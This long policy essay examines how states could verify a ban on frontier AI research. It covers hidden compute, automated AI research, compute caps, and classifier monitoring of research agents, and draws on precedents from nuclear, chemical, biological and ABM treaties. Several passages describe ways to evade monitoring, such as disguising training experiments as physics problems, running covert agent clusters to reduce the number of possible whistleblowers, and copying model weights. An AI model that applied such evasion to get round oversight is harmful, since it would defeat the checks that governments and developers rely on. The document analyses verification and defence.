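Koopmanschap and Barten, who looked only at chip controls, also concluded that finding hidden facilities would be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a violation fell. Satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. In the one test Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the method missed all four smaller sites. They cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

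A forbidden research project could use a cluster small enough to hide. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning from the outside. Inspectors would be unlikely to find it without a tip from someone who had built, supplied or used it.

Using only a small cluster would limit a secret project, because many methods need testing at a larger scale. Larger tests would take more chips, which would make the project easier to find. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much this would slow the project, because there is no public agreement on how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

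Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification. Their owners could use them to test prohibited ideas and to run AI models that do the research. He is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban overall, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

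## What changes when AI systems do the research?

A research ban is easier to check when the research needs people. Perhaps tens of thousands of people could do the forbidden work, and most of them have colleagues who might report them. Capable AI systems would remove both advantages. Anyone with a model's weights (its parameters) can run as many copies as their chips allow.

Tom Davidson studies this scenario at the nonprofit Forethought Research. In *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, he says that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations. A company with a model as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

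With the copies doing the work, fewer people would also know about a secret project. In the earlier example, a project with 300 people had a 95% chance of exposure if each had a 1% chance of revealing it. If AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own) replaced 290 of those people, the chance would fall to about 10%. It is also easier to find ten loyal people than 300.

Scher thinks AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A covert project needs both experts and compute until AI systems can do the research themselves. After that it needs only compute, so checking research would largely mean checking what chips are being used for.

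### How many chips would a secret project need?

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The weights of leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. The MIRI draft treaty leaves a cluster of sixteen H100s unmonitored. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that cluster has 1.28 terabytes of memory and could just about hold such a model.

This cluster could run roughly 80 agents day and night. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, and many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, sixteen H100s at half their full speed could produce 40,000 tokens a second. Chips generate text much less efficiently than they train models, however. If the real figure is a tenth of that, or 4,000 tokens a second, the cluster could run about 80 agents writing 50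 tokens a second each. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could run about 5,000.

These numbers are small compared with those of the leading companies. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The hidden agents would also have to share their chips with their own experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists compute for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks. If new methods depend heavily on experiments, eighty agents on sixteen chips may not achieve much. Limits on hidden compute would therefore still be useful after research is automated, though nobody knows how useful.

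### How far has automation come?

Public benchmarks show rapid progress on the easier parts of research. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers, the top score was about 20% in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later. But as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, such benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside AI companies.

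OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents ran, so it shows how much work OpenAI gives them, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes.

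The agents still needed a lot of help. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures, because compute and the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks.

Anthropic published a different measure in the same month, an index that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic's model Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least at AL3, where the model does large parts of a task under close direction, and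 none was at AL5.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic calls the index a prototype and based it on internal records such as Slack messages. Even if the ratings are right, they show only who does the work, not how much faster Anthropic improves its models as a result.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found a large gap between how well AI agents do engineering and how well they do original research. The researchers took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The people who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

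The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

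Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, so the result may soon be out of date. But the general picture is consistent with an October RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, and that nobody can say how much AI speeds up research because the companies do not report this systematically.

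If AI systems can do the engineering but not yet judge what is worth trying, a research ban aimed at people can still work, because a covert project would need a few good researchers. But it would need far fewer engineers, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers long before automation was complete.

### Could research speed itself up under a compute cap?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. A ban that caps compute limits only one of these inputs. If progress can accelerate without growth in any of them, a fixed cap may become useless much sooner than past trends suggest.

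Their basic model has two main quantities. A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute for the same capability. C is the capability of AI systems. The speed at which A improves is written Ȧ. An elasticity, ε, is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

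The first term measures whether existing methods make new ones easier or harder to find. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where new ideas get harder to find. The product measures the feedback from AI, in which better methods produce more capable models that help find better methods. If the total is above 1, the growth rate rises as methods improve. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls unless somebody adds more people or compute.

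Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability with Epoch AI's index. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research and development at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point. So the feedback is probably still too weak to sustain acceleration, but it is getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will become strong enough in the near future.

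The 9% figure is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports can be unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers about this from staff surveys.

A temporary speed-up could also weaken a ban. In the earlier worked example, methods improved by a factor of three a year, and it took 7.5 years before sixteen H100s could train a dangerous model within a year. Transformer cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress 2 to 20 times faster. That would cut the 7.5 years to between about five months and four years. The effect would presumably be smaller under a cap, because the cap would also limit experiments.

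If governments wait for clear signs that AI progress is accelerating, they could act too late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models whether the effect of a small improvement grows or shrinks over successive development cycles. It concludes that self-amplification can start before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that it doesn't have to start at any particular level of capability. A law that takes effect only when a model passes a certain test might therefore not yet apply when self-amplification starts.

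Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls it "nonsense" that an AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. He argues that such a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is a good argument against a sudden runaway process, but a weaker one against a ban on automated research, because AI systems that still need people and hardware could make a compute cap obsolete years early. Their dependence on hardware also gives inspectors something to check.

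### How could governments control such models?

Barnett thinks it would be far easier to avoid training a model that can automate AI research than to contain one. Scher suggests that a treaty could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability.

Both rules have technical problems. Inspectors cannot yet reliably confirm which data a developer used. A percentage limit also does not cap the total amount of code, since 5% of the eleven trillion tokens used for SmolLM3 is still 550 billion tokens. Tests can show that a model is able to do something, but they cannot establish an upper limit on its abilities, because a model that fails might succeed with different instructions, tools or additional training. Developers also have a strong incentive to build these models, partly because a model that does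 research looks less dangerous than one that designs weapons.

The owner of a trained model like this could keep its weights secret, but a terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. Training also creates many copies, because developers spread the weights across chips and save them repeatedly. Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state. Sarma and colleagues point out that agents doing research inside a company add another risk, because they have access to its most sensitive code, data and models.

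A company cannot easily solve this by deleting the model, because nobody knows how to prove to another country that no copies remain. Even with tamper-proof records of the training, somebody might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which the developer could do more easily than an outside spy. Barnett therefore thinks that creating such a model should at least lead to monitoring of the developer's inference.

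Governments could also require monitored chips to run only approved models. An approved list would be safer than a list of prohibited models, because officials would not have to discover every dangerous model. But they would still need to know that the approved models could not do forbidden research. Developers can filter research knowledge out of the training data, try to make a finished model forget it, or train the model to refuse such requests. None of these methods is reliable yet. Officials would also need a way to verify which model a chip was running without revealing the owner's secrets. Scher compares this with the software locks on films and music, which have a poor record.

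The remaining option is to let capable models run and check what they are doing. Automated classifiers would read prompts, outputs and agents' tool use, and flag forbidden research. Anthropic already does something similar on a large scale. According to Raj, a monitor checks all its research agents' actions before they take effect. In August, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

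This shows that a company can screen agents' work without employing thousands of reviewers. But Anthropic's monitor looks for dangerous behaviour by agents allowed to do AI research. A monitor for a research ban would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary programming, which is probably harder. If it wrongly flagged one decision in a thousand, a billion decisions would produce a million false alarms.

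Cheaters could also disguise their work, for example by presenting a training experiment as a physics problem. Because inference needs so few chips, the screening would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster. Scher expects that companies could easily add AI research to the prohibited uses their classifiers detect, but he thinks it would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the classifiers screen everything.

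Scher expects screening AI systems to raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people through interviews and lie detectors. A false alarm about an agent may delay an experiment, but it does not ruin a scientist's career. Inspectors can also read everything an agent wrote, which they cannot do with a researcher's thoughts. The advantage is smaller when members of the public use the model, because the classifier then also scans their private conversations. Scher suggests that the software show human reviewers only the suspicious ones.

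### Would a ban on automated research be easier to enforce?

In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors). Some critics replied that governments would have to monitor training systems and computing infrastructure around the world, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*.

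That is true for a complete ban, but most current activity is in a few companies with large data centres. These companies already log what their agents do, and two have published measurements of it. Because the agents work on computers the company controls, inspectors inside an established company could probably check automated research more easily than human research, which can happen away from a computer.

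The companies might also cooperate to some extent. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to report publicly on their progress towards self-improving AI, and its chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Defining recursive self-improvement is a bigger problem. Some companies count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only fully autonomous work, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The broad definition would cover years of ordinary AI-assisted programming, but the narrow one would cover nothing that OpenAI or Anthropic says it does today. Companies could therefore accept a narrow ban without immediately changing their work. Such a ban might not prevent much, because AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating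 it, as METR points out.

Companies could also easily avoid a narrow ban if having an employee approve each stage were enough to comply, as it may be under the UK draft. Inspectors could use the agents' logs to see how long the employee spent on each approval and how often she changed anything. A law could state how much human involvement is enough.

Regulators could set the limit between the two definitions. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. A law could prohibit level 5 for every task and level 4 for a few, such as designing new training methods. Epoch AI describes its list as a first attempt. A company that rated its own work would also have a reason to rate it too low. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other measures that could help check these ratings,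 including how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget goes to capital rather than labour.

The ban would have to cover the activity and not just particular models. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced stricter security rules for its Astra model, and over the following week the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. But its researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline. Researchers would probably respond to a ban on named models in the same way, by switching to the best model still allowed.

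A ban on automated research would also do little against a secret state project, because no inspectors would be reading its logs. Human researchers could still improve methods at roughly the present rate. The ban would also stop developers from using AI to work on safety, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for wanting an automated researcher.

Governments still have good reason to restrict automated research first. If it stays in a few companies, inspectors know where to look. If somebody publishes or steals the weights of a model that can do the research, anyone with a small cluster could use it. The ban would then be about as hard to enforce as a ban on human research, and there would be fewer people who could report violations. A government that acted before then would also keep interviews, whistleblower programmes and other checks on people useful for longer.

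## What do weapons treaties show about banning research?

Scher and colleagues expect governments that enforce a research ban to draw on their experience with nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments have been banning weapons for decades, but the main treaties contain very little about research. Most of them control materials, explosions or finished devices and leave scientists fairly free to study what they like. (Secrecy laws, which stop scientists from publishing some of what they know, are a separate tool that governments mostly apply to their own citizens.)

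### Counting plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids countries without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them. It does not mention weapons research, and it describes research on peaceful nuclear energy as a right. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through safeguards, mainly by keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium. Inspectors take the amount a plant had at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there at the end.

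The IAEA judges whether a shortfall matters using the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope), according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to notice a missing significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within about a year if it needs more enrichment.

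Experts dispute these figures. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Measurements are also imprecise. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could disappear without anyone being sure.

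The accounts also cover only the material inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA regularly checked its declared material. The accounts worked better in North Korea, where the agency's analysis in 1992 suggested the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. But the agency could not force the country to comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

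Nobody could set a significant quantity for an idea. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the plant's inventory falls by 8 kg, but an engineer can copy a training method without changing any inventory. It is also unclear how much of a training method someone would need, since half of it may be useless to a student but enough for an expert to work out the rest. Two people can also have the same idea independently, whereas producing plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to extract it. Inspectors could count things that go with research, such as employees, papers or chips, but they couldn't tell from these how close anyone was to a breakthrough.

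### Banning the explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but not designing weapons, simulating them on supercomputers, or doing experiments in which the nuclear material never sustains a chain reaction. About 300 monitoring stations record earth tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017.

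The treaty's drafters hoped that banning explosions would also slow research. Its preamble describes an end to testing as a way to constrain the development of better nuclear weapons. People who think a compute cap would be enough make a similar argument about AI.

The test ban probably does slow some research. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and a government would be reluctant to rely on a complex new design without testing it. But simple designs may not need a test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. American laboratories also responded to the end of testing by investing heavily in simulation, much as AI researchers under a cap would try to learn more from small experiments.

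A compute cap should work better than a nuclear test ban in one way. A nuclear test destroys the weapon and leaves scientists with data, but a training run produces the model itself. A cap on training therefore stops people from making a dangerous model as well as from testing it, as long as making the model requires a run above the cap.

The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, because 44 listed countries must all ratify it first. The United States and China have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea was the only country that openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. The United States has accused Russia of very small tests, which the monitoring stations may be unable to detect.

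### Judging chemicals by their purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. Inspectors often cannot identify a weapon from the chemical alone. For example, water companies use chlorine to purify drinking water, and armies have used it to kill people. The convention therefore counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

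Three lists of chemicals set out what governments have to declare. A laboratory can make less than 100 grams a year of even the most dangerous listed chemicals for research or medicine without any declaration. This threshold works rather like the lower compute limit in the MIRI draft, below which developers can train models without telling anyone.

The convention's lists have sometimes lagged behind the chemistry. From the 1970s, Soviet chemists developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, helped to expose the programme in 1992, shortly before the convention opened for signature. Governments did not add Novichoks to the lists until 2020. But the convention already covered them as weapons, because its main definition of a chemical weapon depends on what the chemical is intended for. A law on AI research could likewise combine a list of topics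 that companies must report with a broader ban that covers methods nobody has listed yet.

The convention combines declarations with inspections. Its inspectors made more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. They had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that governments had declared. These routine visits are cooperative, and the inspectors mainly check whether the declarations are accurate.

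Any member can request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The MIRI draft is much weaker on this point because it requires consensus.

Yet no country has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's first years, the United States accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one after the April 2018 chemical attack in Douma, Syria, instead of launching airstrikes. Governments may worry that a request would reveal what their spies know, that the accused country would retaliate with a request of its own, or that inspectors would find nothing and seem to clear a guilty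 state. These worries would also apply to a suspected AI laboratory, where the evidence would be easier to remove.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked best on weapons that governments admitted having. By 2023, every member with a declared stockpile had destroyed it. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the convention's inspectorate had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. People learned of this violation because there were victims, but chemists who only develop a weapon leave no such evidence.

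### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, also bans development. It covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It does not mention research, partly because early work on a weapon can look just like early work on a vaccine. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

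The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's main sponsors and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued about that explanation for years. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

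This is evidence against relying on whistleblowers to expose secret AI projects. Suppose the programme had 30,000 staff, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of revealing it. The formula used earlier for AI projects would make exposure almost certain, yet it took about 16 years for a senior insider to tell the West. The employees' chances were far from independent, because they lived in a closed country, could rarely travel and often knew only their own part of the work. Many current AI researchers would be harder to isolate, but a state could build a similar organisation, and automation would let it use far fewer people.

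Soviet factories could produce anthrax by the tonne, which the Biological Weapons Convention clearly prohibited, so the Soviet case does not show that the convention failed because it left out research. Other governments lacked a way to test their suspicions. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. AI companies and governments would probably object to intrusive inspections for similar reasons.

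### Where does "development" begin?

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is the closest parallel to the problem of separating research from development. It limited defences against nuclear missiles. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) explains that each country relied on its ability to retaliate after an attack. If one country could shoot down the other's missiles, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other would have a reason to build more missiles.

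The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended areas each, with up to 100 interceptor missiles per area. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area each. Each country checked the other's compliance through what the treaty called "national technical means", mainly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide forbidden activities from them, but there were no inspections on the ground.

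Article V banned some systems much earlier, from the development stage. Neither side could "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Each side could still develop and test fixed land-based systems at agreed test ranges, with no more than 15 launchers in total, according to the State Department (1972).

The treaty did not define development or mention research, so senators asked where research ended and development began. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told them in 1972 that the ban started when a prototype or early working model moved from the laboratory to field testing. One reason was that satellites could not see inside laboratories. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, a paper that argues for missile defence, sums up the testimony from that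 time as "development begins when testing begins".

Scientists could therefore legally build an experimental laser for use in space and test it indoors, but they could not test a prototype outside. The treaty also restricted the sharing of some knowledge. According to the State Department, neither country could give other states blueprints specially prepared for building the systems the treaty limited, but this rule did not restrict the work of inventing those designs.

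Satellites were good at finding large structures. In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country's territory and face outwards, and this one did neither. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar violated the treaty, admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

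American intelligence was much worse at judging what went on inside a building. The Pentagon said a laser at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test range, could probably attack satellites. *The ABM Treaty and National Security* recounts that American visitors in 1989 found a 20-kilowatt laser there, about a hundredth as powerful as the largest American one, and a set of 19 five-watt lasers. American intelligence had picked the right building but greatly overestimated its contents, perhaps because the building used five megawatts of electricity and had a large device for aiming the beam. Satellite images of a data centre leave the same uncertainty about what its chips are doing.

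### Three words in Article II

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down Soviet missiles, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seemed to forbid developing or testing such weapons. But on 6 October 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in a television interview that the treaty permitted both.

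The dispute was about which technologies the treaty covered. Article II defined an ABM system by its function, countering strategic missiles in flight, and described such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Under the traditional reading, these were only examples from 1972, and Article V also covered lasers in space. Under the new reading, the treaty covered only the technologies of 1972, except that it also limited the deployment of later ones.

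Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for the new reading of the ABM treaty. He relied largely on Agreed Statement D, an attached note under which the two countries would discuss limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles". Sofaer argued that the note would be unnecessary if the treaty already covered such systems, and that it implied both sides were free to create them. Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the treaty, said that the Americans had tried to rule out all new defensive weapons and the Soviets "would not agree to that", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US officials say USSR fought ABM treaty curbs on missile-defense tests*.

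Defenders of the traditional reading replied that Agreed Statement D was about fixed land-based systems, which both sides could develop anyway. The negotiating record also strongly supported them. In September 1971, an American negotiator asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, whether the ban on mobile systems covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. The Americans later proposed adding the word "currently" to make clear that the treaty's list of components was not complete. Soviet negotiators called accepting it a significant concession.

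John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser, thought the new reading led to an absurd result. In 1972, the Soviet Union was better at building existing kinds of missile defence in large numbers, while the United States was better at developing new technology. The Soviets would hardly have agreed to a permanent ban that covered their strength but not the American one.

Irish wrote *SDI and the ABM Treaty* (1986) before the government had released the negotiating record. He found the treaty's text less clear than either side claimed, and thought "including" would have introduced its examples better than "currently consisting of". But he leaned towards the traditional reading, because a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race could not work if it covered only old technology. Later evidence makes that reading considerably stronger. Both countries had followed it since 1972, and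 every American negotiator except Nitze rejected the new reading.

The Soviet Union called the reinterpretation "deliberate deceit", and several American allies objected. Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that SDI would keep to the traditional limits for now, although the government considered the new reading legally correct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*, Senator Sam Nunn studied the Senate's 1972 debates and concluded that the Senate had understood "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it was approving a ban on development. In late 1987, Congress barred SDI tests that went beyond the traditional reading.

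So the treaty's limits held, but mainly because allies objected and Congress controlled the money for testing. The treaty's own commission for resolving such questions played little part. For almost four years, the dispute also remained a major obstacle to a treaty on reducing nuclear missiles. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, as its terms allowed, and the withdrawal took effect six months later.

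An AI treaty could easily create the same problem. If it defined frontier AI as a system "currently consisting of" large neural networks trained on specialised chips, a government that invented another approach could claim to be exempt. The MIRI draft partly avoids this by defining superintelligence by what it can do and by letting officials add new research topics. Even so, only the draft's research restrictions would cover a method that needs little compute.

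A less prominent dispute concerned how much testing the traditional reading allowed. The Reagan administration held that engineers could test parts of a system in the field as long as the parts could not do the job of a complete component. Pike, in *Goals of the ABM Treaty*, suggested replacing such arguments with measurements. For example, a laser or telescope with a mirror more than two metres across could count as a component whatever its owner called it. Compute thresholds apply the same idea, though they give engineers an incentive to build something just below the limit.

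### The Soviet attempt to ban research

In March 1985, seven months before the reinterpretation, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would have banned the development of space weapons "including scientific research". The proposal is the clearest example of one superpower asking another to stop military research, and it failed quickly. The CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986) describes how the proposal changed over the next year.

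The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had already admitted that such a ban would be difficult to verify, especially if scientists were only writing papers inside a laboratory. Soviet negotiators therefore tried to allow basic research and ban only "purposeful" research, by which they meant work under military contracts to create a specific weapon. Their test resembled the UK bill's approach to AI, which depends on what a project is meant to achieve.

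The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, complained to visiting American senators that critics kept asking how anyone could check what was in a scientist's brain. He said that verification became possible once the work left the laboratory and involved models and military contracts. By mid-1986, Soviet negotiators had dropped the words "scientific research" and wanted the ban to begin when engineers built a mockup or a test model, even indoors. They offered to open laboratories for inspection.

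The CIA concluded that a ban on research had lacked credibility in the West. But it noted that the new proposal would have stopped nearly the same activities as the old one. The negotiators had mostly changed how they described the forbidden work, from research to building physical objects.

Even that line was hard to draw, because the two countries developed weapons differently. Soviet engineers usually built a mockup after the government had approved full development, while American engineers often built one before choosing a design. The same rule would therefore have stopped American projects at an earlier stage. AI companies also differ from one another in how they organise their work, so a rule based on a stage of development, such as "pilot training runs", could affect them unequally.

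The argument continued at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the talks ended without an agreement.

### Do treaties ban only what others can see?

| Agreement | Object controlled | Visibility | Treatment of research | Compliance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
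| Nuclear safeguards | Uranium and plutonium | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Peaceful research is a right; no mention of weapons research | Most members comply; Iraq hid a programme; North Korea left and tested a bomb |
| Test-ban treaty | Nuclear explosions | Good, except for very small ones | Lawful | Not in force; only North Korea openly tested between 1999 and 2025 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals intended as weapons | Good for declared stocks, poor for small laboratories | Lawful for permitted purposes; weapons development is illegal | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles; Syria used chemical weapons |
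| Biological Weapons Convention | Germs and toxins without a peaceful justification | Poor | Not named; weapons development is illegal | Large secret Soviet programme |
| ABM Treaty | Missile defences | Good for radars, launchers and field tests; poor indoors | Lawful until field testing | One admitted Soviet violation; the United States withdrew in 2002 |

The ABM Treaty and the test ban support the idea that treaties ban only what other countries can observe. The chemical and biological weapons conventions do not, because they also ban development that can take place in an ordinary laboratory. Governments can agree to outlaw something they have little chance of detecting, but they have not managed to verify such a ban. Chemical inspectors mostly check declared sites and stocks, and there are no biological inspectors.

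The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial exception. It prohibited Iran from simulating nuclear explosives on computers and from doing several kinds of experiments useful for designing them. This restricted research itself, including work that needs only a computer. But the restrictions applied to one country already under heavy pressure, not to the powers that had written them. In 2017, the head of the IAEA said the agency had only limited tools to check this part of the deal. The United States left the deal in 2018.

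Treaties spare research partly because it is hard to see, and partly because governments often want to continue it. When American officials drafted their position for the ABM Treaty in 1971, they had a secret programme on fixed land-based lasers for missile defence. Their instructions were to seek a ban on deploying such lasers but keep the right to test them, even though a large laser on a test range would be fairly visible. By contrast, the United States lost little by accepting the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could verify, because it had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969. A ban on AI research would be a much greater sacrifice for a government that expects AI to determine which country leads the world economically and militarily.

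These are only a few agreements, most of them from the Cold War, so they cannot establish a general rule. They do suggest that governments may sign a research ban they cannot verify, and that law-abiding scientists would probably obey it. But such a ban would not convince the United States or China that the other was complying, and the Soviet biological programme shows why neither should assume so.

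The ABM Treaty's solution, a ban on field testing, would also be harder to apply to AI. A missile defence has to be tested outside the laboratory before anyone can rely on it, so the ban also blocked the finished weapon. AI developers can design, train and use a model on the same chips in the same building. The closest thing to a field test is a large training run, which other countries could observe only by monitoring the chips.

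### Are AI chips like plutonium?

In some ways, chips are a good counterpart to fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that nuclear weapons need. Both are physical objects that inspectors can count, and both are so hard to make that only a few plants produce them, so inspectors could start counting there.

AI chips are ordinary commercial goods. Universities, hospitals, banks and games companies buy them or rent time on them, while few organisations have any reason to hold plutonium. Detectors at a border or factory gate can also pick up plutonium's radiation unless it is well shielded, whereas a chip in a suitcase looks like any other electronics.

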